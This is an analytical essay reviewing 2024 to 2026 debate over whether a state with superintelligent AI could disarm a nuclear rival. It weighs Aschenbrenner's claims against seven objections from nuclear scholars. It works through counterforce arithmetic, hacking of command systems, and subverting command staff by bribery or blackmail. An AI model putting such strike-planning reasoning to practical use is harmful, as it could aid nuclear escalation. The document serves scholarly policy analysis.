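# How AGI strategists responded to nuclear experts' objections, 2024 to 2026

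## What a disarming strike would require, and how the responses are classified

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of dissuading an adversary from attacking, or from taking some other unwelcome step, by threatening a nuclear response that would do it more harm than it could gain. Since June 2024, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a state with a large enough lead in AI could escape that threat, either by disarming a nuclear-armed rival or by dominating it while its weapons still worked. Nuclear scholars and foreign-policy analysts have mostly replied that the rival could still retaliate. Much of the disagreement is about how states protect their nuclear forces and what an attacker would have to do to all of them at once.

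In the AI writers' vocabulary, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people or better. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that this last term conflates several different things. A state can hold an overwhelming lead and decline to use it, as the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons.

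### How a nuclear force survives an attack

A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. When two states have this capability, neither can strike first without bringing about its own destruction, which strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD). Second-strike capability depends less on a state's total number of warheads than on how many would survive an attack.

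The United States spreads its weapons across a triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Its land-based missiles sit in silos, hardened underground shafts that can withstand anything but a close hit. Satellites can photograph silos, so an attacker knows in advance where to aim. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, large trucks that move missiles between hiding places in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their roads.

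Submarines are generally the hardest part of a triad to attack. Seawater stops radar, so a hunter has to rely mainly on sound, and modern missile submarines make very little noise. Nuclear-powered submarines have collided underwater because they are so hard for each other to detect.

A state can also save a missile by firing it before the attack lands, which is called launch on warning. The state must decide quickly, because a land-based missile flies between the United States and Russia or China in roughly half an hour. Russia's published 2024 doctrine, summarised in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russian territory among the conditions for nuclear use. Accurate aim at every silo is not enough against such a state, because its missiles may have left before the warheads arrive.

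All of this depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that decide on and transmit launch orders. Nikita Lalwani, who used to work on technology and national security at the White House and joined Winter-Levy in the interview, said the American network has more than 150 systems. They include infrared satellites that detect the heat of a launch, ground radars, and fixed and mobile command posts. Some states' bunkers are about 700 metres underground. States also plan for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear strike had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack wiped out the national command. Kristensen and colleagues believe that a Russian missile regiment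 at Yurya carries no nuclear warheads and would transmit launch codes as a backup.

### The American, Russian and Chinese arsenals

The most convenient side-by-side estimates, for January 2026, are in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
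| Of these, deployed with operational forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Intercontinental missiles on land | 400, all in silos | 324, in silos and on trucks | 475 launchers, in silos and on trucks |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

These are estimates, and the American and Russian ones are likely to become less reliable. New START, which capped both countries' long-range forces and required them to exchange data, expired in February 2026, and Russia had stopped supplying its figures more than three years earlier. Most public accounts also rely on the same small team. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda lead both the yearbook chapter and the country-by-country surveys in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so agreement between those publications is not independent confirmation.

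An attacker would face different problems with each of the three forces. The United States and Russia hold nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda think are on high alert worldwide. The United States relies heavily on its submarines, which carry about 970 deployed warheads. Russia has more deployed warheads on land (about 892) than at sea (704).

China stores nearly all its warheads separately from the missiles that would carry them. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, do not think this invites a surprise attack, because an attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to fit the warheads. China's launchers also sit in tunnels scattered across vast mountain ranges. They say even a large nuclear power could not prevent at least some Chinese missiles from surviving to retaliate. The dispute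 is over whether this judgement about the forces and tunnels of 2026 would hold against a superintelligent attacker.

China's force has more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Many in Washington think China is racing to match the United States, but Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, interprets the Chinese sources differently and links the force's size to Chinese leaders' view of who their main adversary is. The motive matters less to an attacker than the number of targets. China has built 320 silos in three desert fields, spaced about three kilometres apart. The Pentagon believes more than 100 of them hold missiles, but an attacker who could not tell which ones would have to hit all 320.

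The Pentagon also thinks China is moving towards a launch-on-warning posture. Its 2025 report described Chinese satellites that can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, because the silos and satellites would also suit a state that only wanted to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis.

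Dividing the deployed warheads by the number of submarines in service gives a rough average of 80 to 100 warheads for each American submarine, 64 for each Russian one and 12 for each Chinese one, if China's are armed at all. A strike that missed even one Chinese submarine could leave enough warheads to hit twelve cities.

### Three routes past retaliation

In their interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguished three ways an attacker could prevent retaliation: destroy the victim's weapons, stop the launch order, or intercept what the victim fires.

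Destroying the weapons requires a counterforce strike, an attack on a rival's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Strategists call it a splendid first strike if it prevents any meaningful retaliation. The attacker would have to find every submarine on patrol and every missile truck on the move, and hit them at the same time as the silos and bomber bases. AI is supposed to locate the submarines and trucks by combining more data from sonar, satellite radar, magnetic readings and intercepted signals than human analysts can process.

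An attacker does not need to know a mobile launcher's exact location. Most unclassified models assume that the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher could be, and that area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. A launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres if one ignores roads and terrain. After two minutes the area is about 13 square kilometres. Faster image processing could therefore greatly reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs, even if it never revealed the launcher's exact location.

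Stopping the order means disabling NC3. AI is supposed to make cyber operations good enough to blind a rival's early-warning systems or block its commands. Winter-Levy thought this was the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and also the hardest to assess. Even a temporary delay might help, because it would give the attacker more time to hunt submarines and missile trucks. But if the victim noticed the attempt, it could provoke the retaliation it was meant to prevent. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use in response to actions that disable infrastructure its nuclear response depends on.

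The defenders are adopting AI as well. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command. Kristensen and Korda assume that for now AI mostly does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators.

Interception, or missile defence, requires the defender to track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at around 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within their half-hour flight. AI is supposed to help by predicting trajectories, telling warheads from decoys and designing lighter, more agile interceptors.

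An attacker could combine all three, and the effects would multiply. Let *N* be the number of warheads the victim has ready, *d* the share destroyed on the ground or at sea, *s* the share of the survivors that never receive an order, and *i* the share of launched warheads that the attacker intercepts. The number that arrive is then

*N* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *i*)

Russia has about 1,600 warheads deployed on ballistic missiles. Suppose a strike destroyed 95 per cent of them, the launch order never reached the crews of half the remainder, and defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest. Eighty warheads would survive the strike, 40 would be launched and four would get through. No known system comes near such rates against Russia, but the calculation shows why combining methods that each only partly succeed could appeal to a planner.

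This calculation also makes the attacker's task look easier than it is. Warheads on the same submarine survive or are lost together, so one submarine that escaped with its orders intact could fire all 64 of its warheads. Someone would also have to decide whether losing four cities counts as escaping retaliation, which Winter-Levy called a political question rather than a technological one.

### The texts, and four ways to meet an objection

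The exchange began in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, followed in October 2024 with *Machines of Loving Grace*. In February 2025 two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, listed "wonder weapons" among the national-security problems that AGI might create. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, came out in March 2025, and the scenario *AI 2027* came out in April. Later that year Lalwani and Winter-Levy argued in *Foreign Affairs* that deterrence would survive, and were then asked about very rapid AI progress in the 80,000 Hours interview. Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*. OpenAI has published a paper on international security, and two more essays by AI writers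 appeared in 2026.

An author can respond to an objection in one of four ways. In an invented example, a critic points out that a rival could hide a few warheads aboard merchant ships, where no attacker would find them.

| Label | What the author does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded | Accepts the objection in whole or part | "Hidden warheads would survive, and my plan fails against a state that has them." |
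| Answered | Gives a reason against it | "Radiation detectors in ports would find the warheads before the ships sailed." |
| Set aside | Mentions it without a reason that bears on it | "Some worry about merchant ships, but the economic stakes are enormous." |
| Not addressed | Never mentions it | The author describes the attack and leaves out concealed warheads altogether. |

A response can be classified as "answered" whether or not the answer is good. The port detectors might not work, for example, but the author would still have answered the objection. A text can have more than one label, since an author can concede that submarines would survive but dispute the point about mobile launchers.

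Only a name, a quotation, a link or some equally specific trace shows that a later text is replying to a particular critic. Without one, a reader can say only that the text bears on the same point. The survival of submarines, for example, has been a standard point in nuclear strategy for decades, so a writer on AI could have picked it up almost anywhere without reading the critic.

Not mentioning an objection doesn't mean agreeing with it either. An author may never have seen it, may think it too weak to mention, or may be writing about something else. Sometimes the objection was published too late for a reply. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* could not have responded to Lalwani and Winter-Levy's article, which appeared the following year.

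## The objections nuclear scholars raised

Two texts from 2025 contain most of the case against the AGI strategists. In August, Winter-Levy and Lalwani published *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* in *Foreign Affairs*. In September, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, published "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" as a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon draws heavily on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who concludes in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI is unlikely to make a splendid first strike possible.

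These writers raise seven objections, numbered in the table. Some rest on physics, such as how sound travels through seawater, which greater intelligence does not change. Others rest on probability or on politics, meaning what leaders and organisations are willing and able to do.

| | Objection | Rests mostly on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker must find and hit every weapon at the same moment | Physics, especially at sea |
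| 2 | A few surviving weapons are enough to deter | Probability and politics |
| 3 | Nobody can test the attack, so no leader could trust it | Probability and politics |
| 4 | Command systems are redundant, isolated or able to retaliate automatically | Physics and engineering |
| 5 | Weapons can arrive by means other than missiles | Physics and politics |
| 6 | The defender adapts with decoys, jamming and larger forces | Politics |
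| 7 | Organisations must still build and field what an AI invents | Politics |

### What one may assume about a superintelligence

Fearon has a complaint about method that comes before all seven. He thinks debates about AGI tend to turn into "Calvinball", the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If a writer may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, no defence is good enough. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, immediately. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

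Fearon illustrates this with an imaginary back-and-forth. If AGI hacks into a rival's nuclear command system, the rival can disconnect the system from outside networks. If AGI then brainwashes or blackmails the people who run it, Fearon admits he has no answer, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world. If AGI builds a perfect missile shield, the rival can smuggle bombs in. To the suggestion that AGI could catch every smuggler, he replies, "That would really be something." Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, likewise warn against assuming a "godlike" AI.

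Fearon tries to identify some limits on what AGI could do. It could not break the laws of physics. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing coins in private, AGI could not know the choice before the order goes out. It also could not predict whether it will rain in Beijing on a given day far in the future, because the outcome depends on too many small interactions that nobody can observe. Fearon also cites a 2025 RAND working paper by Geist and Alvin Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, in which they look for similar limits in physics and in computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

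Fearon acknowledges that these limits are loose, and the limits on forecasting help a defender less than they seem to. An attacker hunting a missile truck needs to know where it is now and how far it could get before a warhead lands, which doesn't require predicting the distant future. Coin tosses help the defender more, because a driver who picks the next hiding place at random leaves no habit for an AI to learn, although a satellite could still watch the truck drive there.

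### 1. The attacker must find and hit every weapon at the same moment

The attacker has to strike every target at once, because the first explosions warn the surviving forces, whose crews can then launch their missiles and whose trucks can scatter. It therefore has to know where all six of China's submarines and all of its trucks are at the same time. Fearon adds easily overlooked targets such as bombers already in the air and buried stores of warheads that crews could load onto them.

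The attacker faces the hardest physical problems at sea. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said an attacker hunting submarines would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Commercial shipping is making the ocean noisier while submarines are becoming quieter. One proposed solution is a network of sensors and uncrewed vehicles covering the whole sea. He thought this would take an enormous number of vehicles, because most have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Full coverage would also require placing sensors in contested waters, where the rival could sabotage them.

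Submarine specialists mostly agree with him about the next two decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that navies can use new sensors and autonomous vehicles to protect missile submarines as well as to threaten them, and that geography and ocean conditions limit tracking. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for 20 years and beyond. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, AI and advanced acoustics, and found a real improvement only in AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound. Even that improvement was incremental.

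*Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020), from a project at the Australian National University, looked 30 years ahead and concluded that missile submarines were likely to lose their advantages. This conflicts with Stefanick's forecast, but less than it first appears to, because it extends to about 2050. A superintelligence that invented a new kind of sensor could make both forecasts wrong, and Winter-Levy acknowledged that AI might produce methods that nobody can anticipate.

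History also gives some reason for caution. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy said this never came close to allowing a splendid first strike. Still, seawater protected Soviet submarines much less than American ones. Russia and China now tend to keep their submarines nearer home, where their own sensors and ships can guard them.

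Even if every weapon showed up on some sensor, the attacker would have to combine the readings into a single picture, which engineers call sensor fusion. If three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match up their readings, and the number grows explosively with more objects or sensors. According to Fearon, Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that the sensor fusion needed for a splendid first strike is intractable for any computer, perhaps even a quantum one. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. His caution seems right, because computers can find good approximate answers to most real examples of a problem even when it is intractable in the worst case. Geist's argument is stronger if approximate answers aren't good enough, which depends on how many misses the attacker can tolerate.

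Objection 1 is weakest on land, where satellites can image the roads and the United States probably already has large amounts of data. Winter-Levy called the search for missile trucks a classic pattern-recognition problem, well suited to AI.

### 2. A few surviving weapons are enough to deter

Nuclear weapons let a state devastate its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks this matters more than the size of the explosions. His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 per cent of America's. Winter-Levy and Lalwani write that the American economy is almost 1,000 times larger than North Korea's. Before nuclear weapons, a country that weak would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself, and America's thousands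 of additional warheads have not noticeably helped Washington force it to give up its weapons programme.

Fearon compares conflict in the pre-nuclear world to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. If he is right, a country that AI had made vastly richer still could not conquer Russia or China.

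North Korea isn't a perfect test of this, because Seoul is so close to the border that conventional missiles alone could do it terrible damage, as Fearon notes. But the example shows how little a large economic lead can achieve against a state that feels its survival is at stake.

Strategists disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said most academics believe that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so terrible that the attacker would gain nothing by destroying the rest. The other school, damage limitation, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and American policy has long followed it. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, leaned towards the second view. She suggested that a state able to destroy 295 of 300 missiles with reasonable confidence would face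 a very different decision from one that expected all 300 to arrive.

Even an attacker with a very high success rate would probably fail to destroy every target. If it has 300 targets and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. On average, three survive. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need to succeed against each target about 99.98 per cent of the time, or fail fewer than two times in 10,000 attempts.

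In practice, failures would often have a common cause. For example, a software fault could spoil the aim of many missiles, or a deception could hide a whole group of trucks. The next table keeps the 99 per cent success rate for each target, and therefore the average of three survivors, but changes the correlation between failures.

| How failures relate to one another | Chance that none survives | What a bad outcome looks like |
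|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 8% chance of six or more survivors |
| A shared flaw, present one time in ten, lowers the success rate to 90.9%; otherwise it is 99.9% | 67% | 10% chance of a flawed attack, which leaves about 27 survivors on average |
| All attacks succeed or fail together | 99% | 1% chance that all 300 survive |
| Failures offset each other perfectly | 0% | Exactly three survive every time |

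When failures cluster, most of the misses fall in a few disastrous attacks. This makes complete success more likely but raises the risk of a much worse result. One failure can also make another less likely. An attacker with too few ships might be able to follow one submarine only by letting another go, so at least one would nearly always escape.

Correlation is bad for the attacker if the shared flaw comes on top of the failures its planners have already counted. The attacker that needed a 99.98 per cent success rate per target, and achieved it, would have a 95 per cent chance of total success. A one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw that ruins the whole attack would lower that to 85.5 per cent, and better missiles could never raise it above 90 per cent.

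Objection 2 is weakest if a leader is willing to lose a few cities to disarm a rival permanently. Fearon grants that AI could reduce the damage an attacker should expect, but he doubts that many leaders, deciding calmly, would consider the gain worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

### 3. Nobody can test the attack, so no leader could trust it

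Fearon contrasts a disarming strike with an air traffic control system, which a country can test by running it every day. The strike would happen once, under conditions that had never occurred, and would involve thousands of uncertain steps by sensors, missiles, software and people. Planners could simulate it, but the simulation would depend on their assumptions about the enemy. AGI might produce better forecasts, but without real cases to check them against, nobody could easily tell an accurate forecast from a badly misleading one.

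The same difficulty affects an attack on NC3. Winter-Levy explained that hackers could test their malware on a copy of the enemy's network, but the copy would be only as good as their knowledge of a highly secret system. If they tested it on the real network, the enemy might think a nuclear attack had begun. Fearon pointed out that hacking can also make commanders doubt their own equipment, because when something breaks, they can't be sure whether an enemy intrusion or an ordinary fault caused it.

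Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the American president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe the claim and then whether to risk American cities on it. Winter-Levy added that acting on the claim would mean firing hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons.

However, the attacker could test more of this than the objection implies. States test missiles, and a navy that thought it could track every enemy submarine could practice for months in peacetime and check its predictions against later sightings. But the attacker could not rehearse the whole attack against an enemy that was fighting back, which is when a hidden flaw like the one in the calculation above would matter most.

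The objection also assumes that leaders will be sceptical, but some nuclear experts fear they will be too trusting. Kimball warns that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. A president who had seen an AI system be right about everything else for several years might well trust its analysis of submarines too. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that such beliefs can affect what states do even if they are false.

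### 4. Command systems are redundant, isolated or able to retaliate automatically

Given safeguards such as Perimeter and the British prime minister's letters, an attacker could not count on killing a country's leaders and would prefer to disable the network quietly. Fearon's answer is the air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks. He believes nuclear systems must already be air-gapped to a significant degree, and that fear of AI would lead states to apply air gaps more rigorously.

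Some links have to stay open because a headquarters must be able to reach its submarines by radio. Fearon suggests protecting these links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If each code is used only once, even unlimited computing power could not break them. The codes would stop an attacker from forging an order but not from jamming a real one, so states also need several separate ways to send the message.

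Winter-Levy expects any attacker to face this kind of redundancy. States use separate networks with different software and radio frequencies, and parts of them may not be digital, so a flaw in one network may not exist in another. Hackers would also probably need lasting access to their rival's systems, and the longer they stayed, the more likely someone would be to notice.

Fearon adds that disabling a command network would work only temporarily. Unless the attacker also destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government, the victim could repair the network and retaliate later. Malware that broke the weapons themselves might give the attacker more time, he says, citing Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium-enrichment programme. But Stuxnet is also evidence against his confidence in air gaps, since it reached machines that had no internet connection.

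An attacker could also cross an air gap through people. Fearon had no reply to an AGI that could control the staff of a nuclear command system, a power he treated as close to magic. But an attacker wouldn't need mind control if it could bribe or blackmail the right few people. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also noted that states are replacing old analogue and wired equipment with digital systems, which could give hackers more to attack. The strength of objection 4 therefore depends a good deal on how carefully each state builds and staffs its command system, which outsiders know little about.

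### 5. Weapons can arrive by means other than missiles

To end a rival's deterrent by defence alone, a state would need to stop nearly every weapon the rival sent. Fearon thinks physics and engineering make this even harder than a splendid first strike. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a defence that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but would not stop a force the size of Russia's.

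Attackers can also make their missiles harder to intercept. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight. A fractional orbital bombardment system sends a warhead partway around the Earth in orbit, so it can approach from an unexpected direction. Fearon expects that large numbers of such weapons, especially if they manoeuvred at random, would soon overwhelm any computer trying to track them.

A perfect shield would still stop only missiles. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and Fearon asks why they couldn't bring in small nuclear devices too. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Submarines or commercial ships could release underwater drones near important ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, which might even wait on the seabed. Worries about American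 missile defence and the American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited it appear to have helped motivate the project. Poseidon is the best evidence for objection 5 because it shows a state responding to the prospect of a shield as Fearon predicts.

Smuggled bombs are a less convincing deterrent. They can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them, but a state that revealed it had hidden bombs in a rival's cities would start a frantic search and perhaps a war. The state would also have to keep the bombs working and under its control for years, thousands of kilometres from home. If it waited for a crisis before sending them, they might arrive too late. Smuggling therefore seems more like something a desperate state might try than a routine replacement for missiles.

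### 6. The defender adapts with decoys, jamming and larger forces

The critics object that much of the AI writers' case describes what a new technology could do to today's arsenals, when the arsenals would change too. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list many countermeasures, some of them very simple. A state can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or order its crews to use their radios less. It can also jam or destroy satellites. Doubling its launchers' speed would quadruple the area an attacker has to bombard.

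Decoys can save most of a defender's missile trucks without making the trucks harder to destroy or requiring a better AI. Suppose an attacker has 300 warheads and knows the positions of 100 missile trucks. It can fire three at each. If the defender adds 900 dummies that the attacker can't tell from the real trucks, there are 1,000 possible targets. The attacker can hit at most 300 of them, so about 70 real trucks escape on average.

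At sea, a state can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Fearon also relays a suggestion from his colleague Andrew Lim that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Enemy navies could not follow them there, though an attacker would know which lake to search.

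Geist goes further, arguing that AI may favour the side that is hiding over the side that is looking. He describes "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in a review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, explains these as systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. They would exploit the attacker's dependence on data. Winter-Levy gives an example from missile defence, where an AI would have to learn from observed missile tests how to tell warheads from decoys. A rival that knew someone was watching could alter its tests to mislead the AI.

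Deception of this kind also strengthens objection 3. An attacker that seemed to have found every weapon would have to consider whether the defender had wanted it to find those objects. It could be confident of the answer only if it were equally confident that it had seen through every trick.

The main weakness of this argument is time, because a defender has to notice the danger, choose a countermeasure and build it before the attacker acts. Winter-Levy conceded that the Soviet Union had been slow to adapt when the United States was tracking its submarines. He and Lalwani also accepted that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. Fearon allows that AGI could weaken second-strike forces as states now deploy them, so his confidence also depends on the defender responding.

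Adaptation can also make accidental war more likely. Faster missile trucks crash more often. Crews that avoid using their radios may need authority to launch on their own, and a government that fears for its command network may shorten the procedure for ordering a launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are particularly concerned about states with fewer resources and less experience managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

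### 7. Organisations must still build and field what an AI invents

If an AI designed a brilliant weapon, such as the drone swarms in Fearon's example, someone would still have to build factories and organise production, and the armed forces would have to learn to use the drones. This would involve thousands of further decisions, made by people who disagree, compete for money and keep information from one another.

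Fearon supports this with two theorems about collective decisions. Kenneth Arrow proved that when a group chooses among three or more options, no voting rule can combine its members' rankings into a group ranking while satisfying a short list of reasonable conditions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows, roughly, that under any reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences. A superintelligence could not get around either result, because both are mathematically proven.

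The theorems support his argument less than the practical examples do. An army doesn't choose its weapons by a vote that has to satisfy Arrow's conditions, and a dictator can overrule the departments that disagree. Deterrence depends on how long the work takes, and the theorems don't set a minimum time for it.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the practical case more directly, arguing that a state would have to fit powerful AI into large military bureaucracies and that missile defences take years to develop, which gives rivals time to respond. They also point to Afghanistan, where the United States lost to the Taliban after two decades of war despite its enormous technological advantage. The comparison has limits, because the United States was trying to determine who governed Afghanistan, while a state that only wanted to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons would not have to govern the country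 afterwards.

Objection 7 applies strongly to anything that needs new hardware, such as sensors spread across an ocean, but much less to software. If a state already has the satellite pictures and intercepted signals, a better program for analysing them needs no new factory, and its rivals may never detect it. Even then, as Winter-Levy pointed out, someone would have to test the program, revise military plans around it and persuade a leader to act on the results.

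### What arms-control writers discussed instead

Arms-control outlets in the same period gave more attention to AI inside nuclear command than to disarmament by superintelligence. In *Arms Control Today*, Kimball worried that AI would leave commanders less time to think and give them ready-made lists of options that omitted more creative solutions. He called on nuclear states to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He mentioned self-improving AI only as something that would add to these dangers.

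Slovic and Lin (2026) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could start a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to their 2024 article on the opportunities and risks of putting AI into the nuclear chain of command.

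The question of a disarming strike reached readers of *Arms Control Today* in early 2025, when the magazine published *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Herbert Lin's admiring review of Geist's book. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Lonergan (2025) contrasted Geist's view of deception with *Superintelligence Strategy*. She limited her own analysis to existing technology, though she thought much of it could also apply to the next generation.

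Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, expects states that lack confidence in their second-strike forces to be more likely than confident states to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. On that view, a state that believed a rival's AI could disarm it might automate part of its own nuclear response, even if the belief was false.

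## Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could remove a nuclear deterrent

Leopold Aschenbrenner had already claimed in June 2024 that a state with superintelligence could remove a rival's nuclear deterrent, which these critics think is nearly impossible. *Situational Awareness* is 165 pages long (Fortune, 2025), but only a few paragraphs, in a chapter on competition with China, discuss destroying a rival's nuclear forces. They depend on two earlier steps in his argument: AI has to speed up research enormously, and one state has to get there well before the other.

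### How a two-year lead becomes a twenty-year one

Aschenbrenner expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027. In an interview released with the essay, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a developer could then run the equivalent of 100 million researchers and perhaps fit a decade of AI progress into one year. He expected this to lead to superintelligence within a year or two, after which a billion superintelligent scientists and engineers would turn to robotics, weapons and other fields. In an earlier chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he predicts that they would compress a century of human research into years, and a century of military research into less than a decade.

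If a century of progress took ten years, a two-year lead over a rival would be worth 20 years at the normal pace, and a three-year lead would be worth 30. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

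Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the war is weak evidence about whether a technological lead can prevent nuclear retaliation. But the coalition's hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers did resemble a disarming strike. Coalition aircraft searched for weeks, and a survey that the US Air Force commissioned afterwards found no firm proof that they had destroyed even one launcher, as opposed to decoys and other vehicles.

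Aschenbrenner told Patel that American labs would have the two-year lead if they kept their secrets, but he thought their security was so poor that China could steal the key methods or even a finished model. Two years later, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found substantial support for Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure, but judged that the political changes he called for, including the security measures meant to protect the lead, had mostly not happened or had been reversed.

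Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead of a few months might be enough, because AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. The first superintelligences might then shut down a rival's military by hacking, or control swarms of small drones that threatened to kill its leaders and their families. The Gulf War comparison can't support his claim about a few months, because six months at ten times the normal pace is only five years of progress.

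### The nuclear passage

Aschenbrenner thinks the military advantage from superintelligence would probably be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". He argues that the leading state could destroy its rival's military power without suffering significant casualties.

Aschenbrenner describes all three ways to avoid nuclear retaliation that Lalwani and Winter-Levy later distinguished. In his account, better sensors and analysis would locate mobile launchers and even the quietest current submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would secretly enter the rival's territory, find its nuclear forces, sabotage them and kill the people in command. Better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He adds that superintelligence might find a completely new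 method, such as deactivating nuclear weapons remotely.

Drones are Aschenbrenner's best answer to the problem of hitting every target at once. A drone sitting beside a launcher would give the victim almost no warning, compared with up to half an hour for a missile. The attacker would still have to hide all the drones until the last moment, since one captured drone could reveal the plan. Submarines would be harder to attack this way. In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner said that mosquito-sized drones would take out the submarines too, but he did not explain how such small machines would cross an ocean, receive orders underwater or damage a thick steel hull.

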